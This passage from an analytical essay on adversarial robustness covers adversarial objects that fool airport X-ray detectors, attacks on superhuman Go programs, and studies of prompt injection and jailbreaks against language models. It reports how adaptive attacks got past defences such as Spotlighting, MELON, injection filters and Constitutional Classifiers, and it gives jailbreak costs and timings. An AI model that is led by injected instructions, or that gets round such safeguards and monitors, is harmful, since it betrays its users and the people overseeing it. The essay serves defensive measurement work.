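They scored the detectors by mean average precision. For each image, a detector draws boxes around suspicious items and gives each box a label, such as "folding knife", and a confidence. If $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number of items missed, then

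$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

An operator who accepts only high-confidence boxes gets few false alarms but misses more items. Accepting low-confidence boxes as well raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, or $\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$. The final score is the mean over all item types, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

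A detector called DOAM scored 91.35 on clean bags and 76.17 with the designed objects at random places in the bag. When Liu and colleagues searched for the placement that would damage its performance most, it scored 33.16, so the search accounts for 43 of the 58 points lost. An airport that tested its software with randomly placed objects would get a score of around 76, but a smuggler packs his own bag and can try to use the most damaging placement. He can't count on its full effect, because luggage moves about. After small shifts and turns of the objects, DOAM scored 50.97.

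Even the random placements weren't ordinary accidents, because Liu and colleagues had designed the objects to fool a detector. They had a better control in a digital test, in which they added objects to existing X-ray images of blades and compared plain metal spheres with objects designed against the particular detector.

| Detector | Clean images | Plain objects added | Designed objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
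| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |

Accuracy on clean images correctly predicted which detectors would cope best with plain clutter, as the order is the same in both columns. It predicted resistance to designed objects less well. Faster R-CNN, the least accurate detector by seven points, scored highest against them. Its lead is tiny and the other three kept their order, so four detectors can't show that accuracy is irrelevant. The size of the losses is more informative than the ranking, as the detectors lost between 6 and 12 points with plain objects and between 42 and 53 with designed ones.

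Some results support the view that attackers exploit ordinary weaknesses. On digital images, DOAM was best at finding scissors and worst at finding straight knives, both with and without an attack. But with the real bags, its ranking of folding knives and scissors reversed. Without an attack, DOAM scored 98.05 on folding knives and 84.17 on scissors. Under attack, it scored 18.35 and 66.33.

The most informative result comes from a defence in which Liu and colleagues retrained DOAM on images with plain patches added at random. Its score on clean images hardly changed, from 74.06 to 73.94, but its score against designed objects roughly doubled, from 23.05 to 46.69. A buyer who compared the two versions on clean bags would have found almost no difference. The result also gives some support to the view that manipulation exploits ordinary error, because training on harmless clutter helped. A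 smuggler might undo part of the gain by redesigning his objects against the retrained detector.

The score also counts labelling errors, so a score of 33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the knives would reach the aircraft. A detector that finds a folding knife but calls it a utility knife loses points, although the alarm would still sound. In a digital variant of the attack that aimed to make items vanish altogether, DOAM scored higher (38.82 rather than 23.05) but missed more items (1,632 rather than 1,274). Human inspectors also look at the images, and Liu and colleagues expect a real smuggler would still struggle to get past them. They reported the weakness to two companies that provide luggage screening and to a user at an airport checkpoint.

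No one appears to have published a later test that repeats the experiment on luggage or tries it on a manufacturer's own software. The best direct evidence about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scanner is therefore from 2023 and comes from research detectors.

### Three detectors in a row

An airport might respond by installing three detectors. If each misses 1% of prohibited items and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same item is

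$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million. This may be a fair estimate for ordinary bags. But a smuggler doesn't need three separate accidents if one object fools all three detectors.

The printed objects came close to doing so. Liu and colleagues designed them using only DOAM, but the objects also cut Faster R-CNN's score from 95.35 to 24.67 and LIM's from 96.20 to 29.46, both larger falls than DOAM's. These scores aren't miss rates, so they don't give the chance of getting past all three detectors. But suppose a bag that fools one detector has an even chance of fooling each of the other two, independently. The smuggler then gets past the other two with probability 1/4, not the 1/10,000 the airport had calculated.

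The three detectors had too much in common for their mistakes to be independent. Liu and colleagues built them all on the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, and trained them on the same collection of X-rays. An airport that buys detectors from three manufacturers could unknowingly have this problem if the manufacturers all started from the same free software.

Detectors that differ more may share fewer weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) made small digital changes to ordinary photographs to fool one detector, then tried the photographs on others. One attack made against the detector YOLOv3 reduced Faster R-CNN's ability to locate objects by 95.2%, but reduced that of DINO, a newer detector built on transformers (the network design behind language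 models), by only 29.9%. When they made the same attack against a detector with the same type of backbone as DINO's, DINO's ability to locate objects fell by 43.4%, so sharing that type of component removed some of the protection that came from having a different design.

DINO was also the most accurate detector in the study, which fits the view that more accurate models resist attacks better. However, Winter and colleagues tested it only with attacks they had made against other detectors. An attack aimed directly at DETR, an earlier transformer-based detector, cut its mean average precision to 13.23. That attack was fragile, because the score recovered to 66.56 when Winter and colleagues resized the altered images to their original dimensions. They did not test physical objects, so the results may not carry over to luggage.

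For language models, how much protection a second model adds depends on which model the attacker has already got past. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections against agents that browse websites. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model in the comparison, also worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Weaker models used to check a strong model's decisions may therefore add little protection against someone who has already found a way past the strong one.

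### Programs that beat every human at Go

The luggage detectors may be vulnerable because they are not good enough yet. DOAM scored only about 41 on straight knives before anyone attacked it. Poor ordinary performance could not explain a successful attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into positions with a large ring of stones, where KataGo failed to detect that its group was in danger. The same attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs some of the time without further training, and human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

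Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness. They considered Go an unusually favourable case for defence because the attacker can only make legal moves, and because the game is already a contest between two opponents, so a stronger defence need not make the program worse at normal play. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

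KataGo's developer had tried the simplest repair, starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker but lost to new ones. For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, which then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they built a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, in case the network design was causing the weakness.

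The amount of search also affected the results. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and 64 search steps are enough for it to play at a superhuman level. The second and third rows below show results for the same attacker at two levels of search, taken from *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the work.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
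|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. But training a successful attacker often took little computing power, in this case less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps against the December 2023 version by exploiting an unrelated weakness that led the program to give away two stones for no reason.

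KataGo's blunder could still be an ordinary error due to inexperience. The program learned by playing against itself, so it rarely met an opponent who built such rings, and Tseng and colleagues think this form of training is a likely cause. Broader experience might then fix the weakness, but KataGo's strength against normal opponents still did not predict it. Inexperience would also have to explain why the repaired versions, which had seen many ring positions, still lost to slight variations that people find no harder to handle.

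No published Go program appears to have withstood newly trained attackers since then. However, Go programs are older, narrower systems, and language models learn from far more varied material.

### Does size help?

In some of the earliest evidence on language models, the larger model was easier to manipulate. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports experiments from 2022 in which injections diverted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in 24.28% of attempts, and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, in only 7.85%. This is probably because a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. GPT-2's lower rate reflects a weaker ability to follow instructions more than resistance to the attacker, and it would often have failed an honest user too.

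The study claims that larger models have remained more vulnerable ever since, but other research shows no consistent pattern. Zaremba and colleagues cite two results from 2024. Ren and colleagues found that models with more pre-training did worse on jailbreak benchmarks, while Howe and colleagues found that larger models without special defence training were modestly more robust on most tasks, though not reliably.

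*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It compares three reward models, which score the quality of other models' answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Their developers trained all three on the same 26 million pairs of answers and, as far as the researchers know, never trained them against attacks. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the hardest to manipulate, and an attack that inserted sentences into the text succeeded more often as the models grew. This is evidence that making a model larger does not by itself make it more resistant, though three models are a small sample, and the smaller two started from a slightly later version of the underlying language model than the largest.

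Size may matter more when combined with adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares what attackers and defenders gain from extra computing power on several classification tasks, including spam filtering. For every model tested, attackers gained more than defenders who used the extra power for adversarial training. If the trends continue in larger models, defenders might eventually have the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the models tested.

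### Does longer reasoning help?

OpenAI's study of reasoning time provides the strongest experimental support for the better-models view. Zaremba and colleagues tested two of the company's own models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage of text. An attacker who controlled the passage tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven.

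The researchers varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the passage or the number of attempts, and how long the model reasoned. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. They found the same trend when a model looked up an answer on a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

In some cases, a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first. A model has to reason somewhat to multiply the correct answer by seven, so one that barely reasons can't carry out the attack. This resembles the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A low attack success rate can come from either resistance or incompetence, and researchers can tell which only if they also measure how well the system does its normal job.

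Most of these tasks had clear rules, and longer reasoning helped less where the rules were vague. The researchers also devised an attack that tries to make the model reason less, which would remove the protection.

Other research suggests that longer reasoning helps only under some conditions. Wu and colleagues found that it made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning. They warn that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it and models that use tools while they reason remain vulnerable. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that less robust models also benefited from extra reasoning when attackers could make only smaller changes.

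Increasing KataGo's search is similar, because the program uses more computing power on each decision without new training. Sixteen times as much search reduced one attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%, which is a large improvement but still a high win rate against a superhuman opponent.

### Successive models under attack

Companies change many things at once between models, including size, data, reasoning and defence training. Comparing their products can therefore show whether models are becoming harder to manipulate, but not why.

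*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a public competition in which outsiders attacked agents from several companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable: 8.5% of about 19,600 attacks succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks succeeding. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted better than Nova 1 Premier, from the previous generation. Among Anthropic's models, resistance increased from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet to Opus.

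Across all the models, the correlation between the attack success rate and the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was $r = -0.31$. The negative sign fits the better-models view, since attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models. But $r^2$ is about 0.1, so a linear fit would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rate between models. With $p = 0.3$, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about three times in ten if there were no relationship.

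*INFUSE*, the October 2026 benchmark, reports a less consistent pattern. Attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4, less than half the 26.3% rate for the older GPT-5, which looks like progress between versions. But they succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview (41.9%) than against OpenAI's much older GPT-4o mini (33.8%). The average across all models was 19.6%.

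Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates on *INFUSE*, at 8.4%, but its success on users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who usually failed to steal a file could still quite often have stopped the assistant from doing its work, and the attack success rate doesn't count this disruption.

A buyer could draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5's resistance depending on which test they read. It was the most resistant model in the *TRAP* comparison and among the more robust in the public competition, yet on *INFUSE* it did worse than its much smaller version. The tests gave the models different tools and different attacks, so a model's resistance in one setting may be a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Without a single measure of resistance, it is hard to show either that ordinary reliability predicts it or that it doesn't.

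*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on a more ordinary office job, producing compliance documents from business files that contained planted text. Claude Sonnet detected nearly all the injections except those that falsified information, while Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, detected fewer than 85%. One model detected an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040 instead. But when Claude Sonnet detected an attempt to extract confidential data, it included the internal reference number in its warning.

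In these tests, several recent models resist better than their predecessors, and longer reasoning can help without special training, which gives some reason for optimism about the trend. The current level of resistance is less reassuring, since even a 0.5% success rate over 12,000 attempts means about 60 successful attacks. If each attempt had an independent chance of success at the competition's average rates, an attacker would need eight attempts for an even chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. A person might give up before making 139 attempts, but a program that sends emails automatically probably wouldn't. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from failed ones could need far fewer.

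### A comparison that would settle it

A developer could test the better-models view directly by training several versions of one model that differ only in size. The developer would measure each version's ordinary reliability, perhaps with the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues, and then give adaptive attackers the same budget to break each one.

Ordinary reliability would predict resistance if successful attacks took steadily more effort as ordinary errors fell, and the rate of increase would show whether the gain was large enough to matter. The comparison of the three reward models is the closest test of this so far, and it doesn't show such an increase. A study that covered a wider range of model sizes and searched equally hard for each model's weaknesses could give a different result.

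The developer could also keep the model's size fixed and vary the training against attacks. If two versions then made the same ordinary errors but one took ten times as much effort to break, an airport or a company that looked only at reliability would have no way to choose between them. In a small example, Liu and colleagues' retrained detector scored the same as before on clean images and twice as high under attack. Only the developers can run the full comparison on the leading language models, because outsiders can't retrain them under controlled conditions.

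## Can resistance be measured when attackers adapt?

An airport can measure its scanner's reliability by running 10,000 ordinary bags through it and counting the mistakes. If the scanner gets 100 wrong, its error rate is about 1%, and a standard calculation puts the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. More bags would narrow that range. The estimate is sound as long as the bags resemble the ones passengers bring, and the testers don't need to be good at fooling scanners.

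To measure resistance, someone has to search for the bag that fools the scanner. If $T$ is the set of inputs the testers try, and $A$ is again the set an attacker can find and submit, then $T$ is only part of $A$, so

$$\max_{(x,y)\in T}\ell(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{(x,y)\in A}\ell(f(x),y) = L_A(f).$$

One successful smuggling attempt proves that the scanner is vulnerable. If the testers find no way past it, either the scanner is resistant or they searched badly, and the score is the same either way. Testing more bags of the same kind may not help, because a smuggler can pack a different kind.

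### Twelve defences under a stronger search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that measured resistance depends heavily on how well testers search for attacks. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had let almost no attacks through when their developers tested them. Those tests typically used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

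Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on what the user asked for. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

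The first percentage is the share of ready-made attacks that worked. The second is the share of scenarios in which the search eventually found a working attack, so it is not the chance that any single email succeeds.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 2% of the time on the static version of AgentDojo and 96% of the time under adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters, which are separate programs that check for signs of an attack. Their attacks got past three of the filters more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time.

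MELON, another of the 12, relies partly on secrecy. It runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times, since something other than the user probably prompted them. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew its full design succeeded 95%. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the 95% figure is the better guide, because the design will probably leak.

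Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people together beat all 40 challenges, which varied the defence, the model and the task. On a smaller set of cases that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. This compares one program with the combined best results of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But a company that relied on the program alone would have missed almost a third of these weaknesses.

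Even deciding whether an attack has worked can be difficult. Researchers often use another model to judge this, and an attacking program can learn to get high scores from that model without the attack working. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

These results don't predict how often a real criminal would succeed. The attackers sometimes had information that an outsider wouldn't, such as a filter's confidence score. The researchers also wanted to know whether they could break each defence, however much computing it took. The researchers still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

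### An older lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers had already faced this problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The main flaw was that defences obscured the gradient, the calculation that shows an attacker how changing each pixel would affect the output, but left the errors in place. The classifiers looked resistant because the usual attacks stopped working.

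In 2020, Croce and Hein assembled a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. When they ran it on more than 50 defended models, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A common set of strong attacks makes it harder to get a good score from a careless test. But the set is fixed, and according to Talluri, newer kinds of attack can reverse the order of models on a leaderboard.

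Researchers don't need to search for attacks if they can prove that none exist. For some image classifiers, they can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The program that checks the proof must also be correct, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established checkers. Such a proof is harder for an email assistant, because nobody has an equally simple way to describe everything a stranger might write.

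A good average can also hide a weakness. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks in each of nine languages and none in a tenth. It stops 89% on average, but anyone who discovers the gap will write in the tenth language. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 when they tested 16 image models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing against an attacker who could pick the most damaging attack.

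Talluri tested leading models and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. The study by Dai and colleagues is stronger evidence, because Talluri's paper has a single author and is about that author's own testing software.

### Have any defences held up?

Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to screen conversations with its models, lasted longer than most defenses. People spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced what it believes was the first automated attack to get past them. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifiers had blocked an input. The 3,700 hours were good evidence about what people could do by hand, but they couldn't rule out a new kind of automated search.

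Some of the newest models get perfect scores on static tests. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques and tried them on four companies' leading models in July 2026. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found no universal attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But they deliberately left out every method that revises an attack after seeing how the model responds.

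GPT-5.6 Sol had done much worse against people who could revise their attacks. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the model's release, often within hours. AISI's testers could see the monitoring system's reasoning and verdicts, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, so Timm and colleagues may have tested a better-defended version. However, AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

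These results do not cover designs like CaMeL, where an attacker has to find a flaw in the surrounding software, as Garby and colleagues did. No defence that depends on recognising attacks appears to have withstood a well-resourced adaptive search, although some have made the search take much longer.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

The success rate of single attempts can be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds. This is why Willison considers 99% a failing grade. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article on the International AI Safety Report, reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success.

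Attempts on the same target often aren't independent, though. One user's assistant may have settings that make it fall for an attack every time, while another's never does. Let $p$ be the chance of success per attempt, which can differ between targets. After $n$ attempts on each target, the expected share of targets that have broken at least once is

$$S_n = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big].$$

The table shows three situations in which the average chance per attempt is 1%.

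| How the 1% arises | Broken after 1 attempt each | Broken after 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target breaks on 1% of attempts | 1% | 63% |
| Half the targets break on 2% of attempts, and half never break | 1% | 43% |
| 1% of targets always break, and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

A test that tries each target once can't distinguish these situations, so anyone who reports a success rate should also report the number of attempts per target. If the average chance is 1% and the attacker learns nothing from his failures, 100 attempts can achieve at most the 63% in the first row. An attacker who does learn can raise $p$ as he goes, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search did.

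The risk also depends on whether the attacker cares which target he hits. In the last row, a thief who wants Maria's contracts has a 1% chance however often he writes to her. If he would take anyone's contracts, he can write once to each of 100 people and have a 63% chance of finding at least one vulnerable assistant. Maria might accept a 1% risk, but a company with a million customers would have about 10,000 whose assistants always break.

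A failed attempt may also cost the attacker something. Suppose each failure gets him caught with probability $d$, and he otherwise keeps trying until he succeeds. His chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

A smuggler might have a 1% chance of getting a pistol past an airport scanner and a 50% chance of arrest each time he fails. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or is arrested, his overall chance of success is about 2%. Someone attacking an email assistant from throwaway accounts might have the same 1% chance per attempt but only a 0.1% chance of getting caught after each failure, so he would eventually succeed about 91% of the time. The same weakness is much more likely to be exploited in the email assistant than in the scanner.

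### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, they can solve

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

If the true success rate of attacks were above 1%, 300 attacks in a row would all fail less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ failed attacks in a row, we can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below about $3/n$. But this assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, and a real attacker has no reason to use that source.

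The FAR.AI results show how much the source of the attacks matters. Timm and colleagues chose 1,000 of their attacks at random from the possible combinations of techniques, and one experienced attacker built the other 500 from the same techniques.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
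| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

A tester who tried only 100 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had about a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. Nearly half of the expert's attacks on it were universal jailbreaks, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model.

For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the $3/n$ rule puts the rate among random attacks below about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so at a rate of 0.3%, more than 300,000 would work. A random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely, but they can't rule it out.

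Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may also have undercounted the jailbreaks it found. In a comparison with human judgements, the automated grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, usually below the 75% needed to count as universal. The researchers think the error rates are similar enough across models that the ranking still holds, which seems plausible given the large differences between the models' results.

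### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

A success rate depends heavily on who chose the attacks, so some testers measure how much effort the first successful attack takes. AISI, for example, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024–25, and The Decoder and OpenAI report AISI's findings on two later models.

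| Model | Type of harmful request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The roughly 40-fold increase between the first two models is real progress on one of the most heavily defended subjects. It happened partly because the experts could break the earlier model with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the later model. The table doesn't show whether progress then stopped, because the last two rows concern a different subject and the GPT-5.6 testers had unusual access. After AISI broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

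AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, but the effort needed to find them varies widely, even among models released at about the same time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, AISI's red-team lead puts the time at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models, five hours for others, and only ten minutes on some subjects. A buyer who heard only the longest time would overestimate resistance in the other cases.

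Counting expert hours leaves out other kinds of effort. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's team using its own software to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. A few hours of a specialist's work can therefore depend on software that took much longer to write, and a newcomer would have to build or obtain something similar.

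Computing time can't simply replace expertise either. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded 10% of the time, and 0% after OpenAI improved the defences. AISI's experts still found working jailbreaks within hours, though they had extra information. The 0% is also a static result, since it covers only one attack that OpenAI already knew about.

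FAR.AI reports attack effort in dollars. With its toolkit and random search, finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000, if one exists. It describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject tested, but the technical report requires an attack to be universal in only one subject.

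These prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 figure has the same weakness as the bound from 300 failures, because it is an estimate for an attacker who keeps combining known techniques in the same way, and one who adapts might pay less.

Designers can use a measure of effort to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. A $14,000 search for a working attack would deter most people who want a $200 refund from an airline's chatbot, but not a gang that could use the same attack on 10,000 bookings. The cost also falls sharply once someone publishes a successful attack, because the next person only has to copy it. How long a system stays safe depends partly on how quickly its developers learn of an attack and fix the weakness.

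The most informative result would be a curve showing how often attackers succeed as their budget grows, because two systems with the same success rate after an hour of attacks may have very different rates after a week. Zaremba and colleagues did something similar when they varied the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning time together.

### What a checkable claim has to state

Nobody can check a claim such as "our assistant blocks 99% of prompt injections". Owotogbe and colleagues require a robustness claim to name the condition of the test, and when attackers adapt, that has to include who searched and how hard. For Maria's assistant, a checkable claim might look like this, with invented numbers:

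> The attacker wants the assistant to forward a private file and can only send email to the user. Three experienced testers had the full design and source code of version 4.2. They spent 200 hours in total and sent up to 1,000 emails to each of 50 test mailboxes, changing their attacks as they learned. They obtained a file from two mailboxes. With the same defences switched on, the assistant completed 83% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86% without them.

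The first sentence is the threat model. Maria can see from it that the result doesn't cover a thief who can also edit her shared documents. The limit of 1,000 emails matters because the same assistant might have protected all 50 mailboxes if the testers had sent only one email to each.

The claim also includes what the testers knew and how long they worked. If a company leaves out these details, a reader can't tell whether attacks failed because the defence was strong or because the testers were inexperienced. The version number matters too, because a later update can remove one weakness and add others. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four subjects.

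The last sentence covers honest use because an assistant could also avoid attacks by refusing to open email. Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch many of the successful attacks without also flagging many more harmless messages. Reducing wrongful refusals can also come with more unsafe answers. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their filters, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology requests, up from 4.2%.

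Another team could then repeat the test with the same access, 200 hours and email limit. If it obtained files from 20 mailboxes instead of two, Maria would know that the original testers had missed most of what they could have found.

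## Can resistance be trained in, and what does it cost?

In the invented claim about Maria's assistant, the defences reduced ordinary success by three percentage points. Real defences have drawbacks too, and their size varies a great deal between methods. The most direct method is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training so that it learns to withstand the attacks.

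### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{S}$ for the changes an attacker may make to an image, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum represents the attacker's task of finding the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the developer's task of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

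Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated both in turn. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and let the attacker change each value by at most 8. One round of training went like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and shift every colour value at random within the limit.
2. Compute how each value affects the loss, and move it two levels in the direction that raises the loss.
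3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

Training against an attack that takes seven steps for each adjustment of the weights requires roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues used a cruder attack with a single large step, which requires less computation, the network learned to resist that attack but still failed against the stronger one. The network also has to be big enough. Small networks trained against the stronger attack gave every image the same label.

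An ordinary network of the same design labelled 95.2% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Under the strongest attack in the study, the adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% correctly. Handwritten digits were much easier. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered digits only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network still labelled 89.3% correctly under attack.

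The formula takes the worst change to each image but averages over ordinary images. It also covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the limit used in training, and a smuggler who designs an object from scratch has no such limit.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that resistant networks might be within reach. The best score under attack on the same photographs has since risen to about 74%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). People score only about 90% on the attacked images, mostly because about a tenth of the attacks alter the picture so much that its label no longer fits. The study estimates that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ operations of training to match them, even with unlimited training pictures, which would take 25,000 leading AI chips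 about 3,000 years. The estimate assumes present methods, and a better one could make it obsolete. Networks still trail people here even though the photographs are tiny and fall into only ten classes, the attacks are small and precisely defined, and researchers have worked on the problem for years.

### One dependable clue and thousands of weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether the lost accuracy came from the training or from the task itself. They constructed a task in which no training method can avoid the loss.

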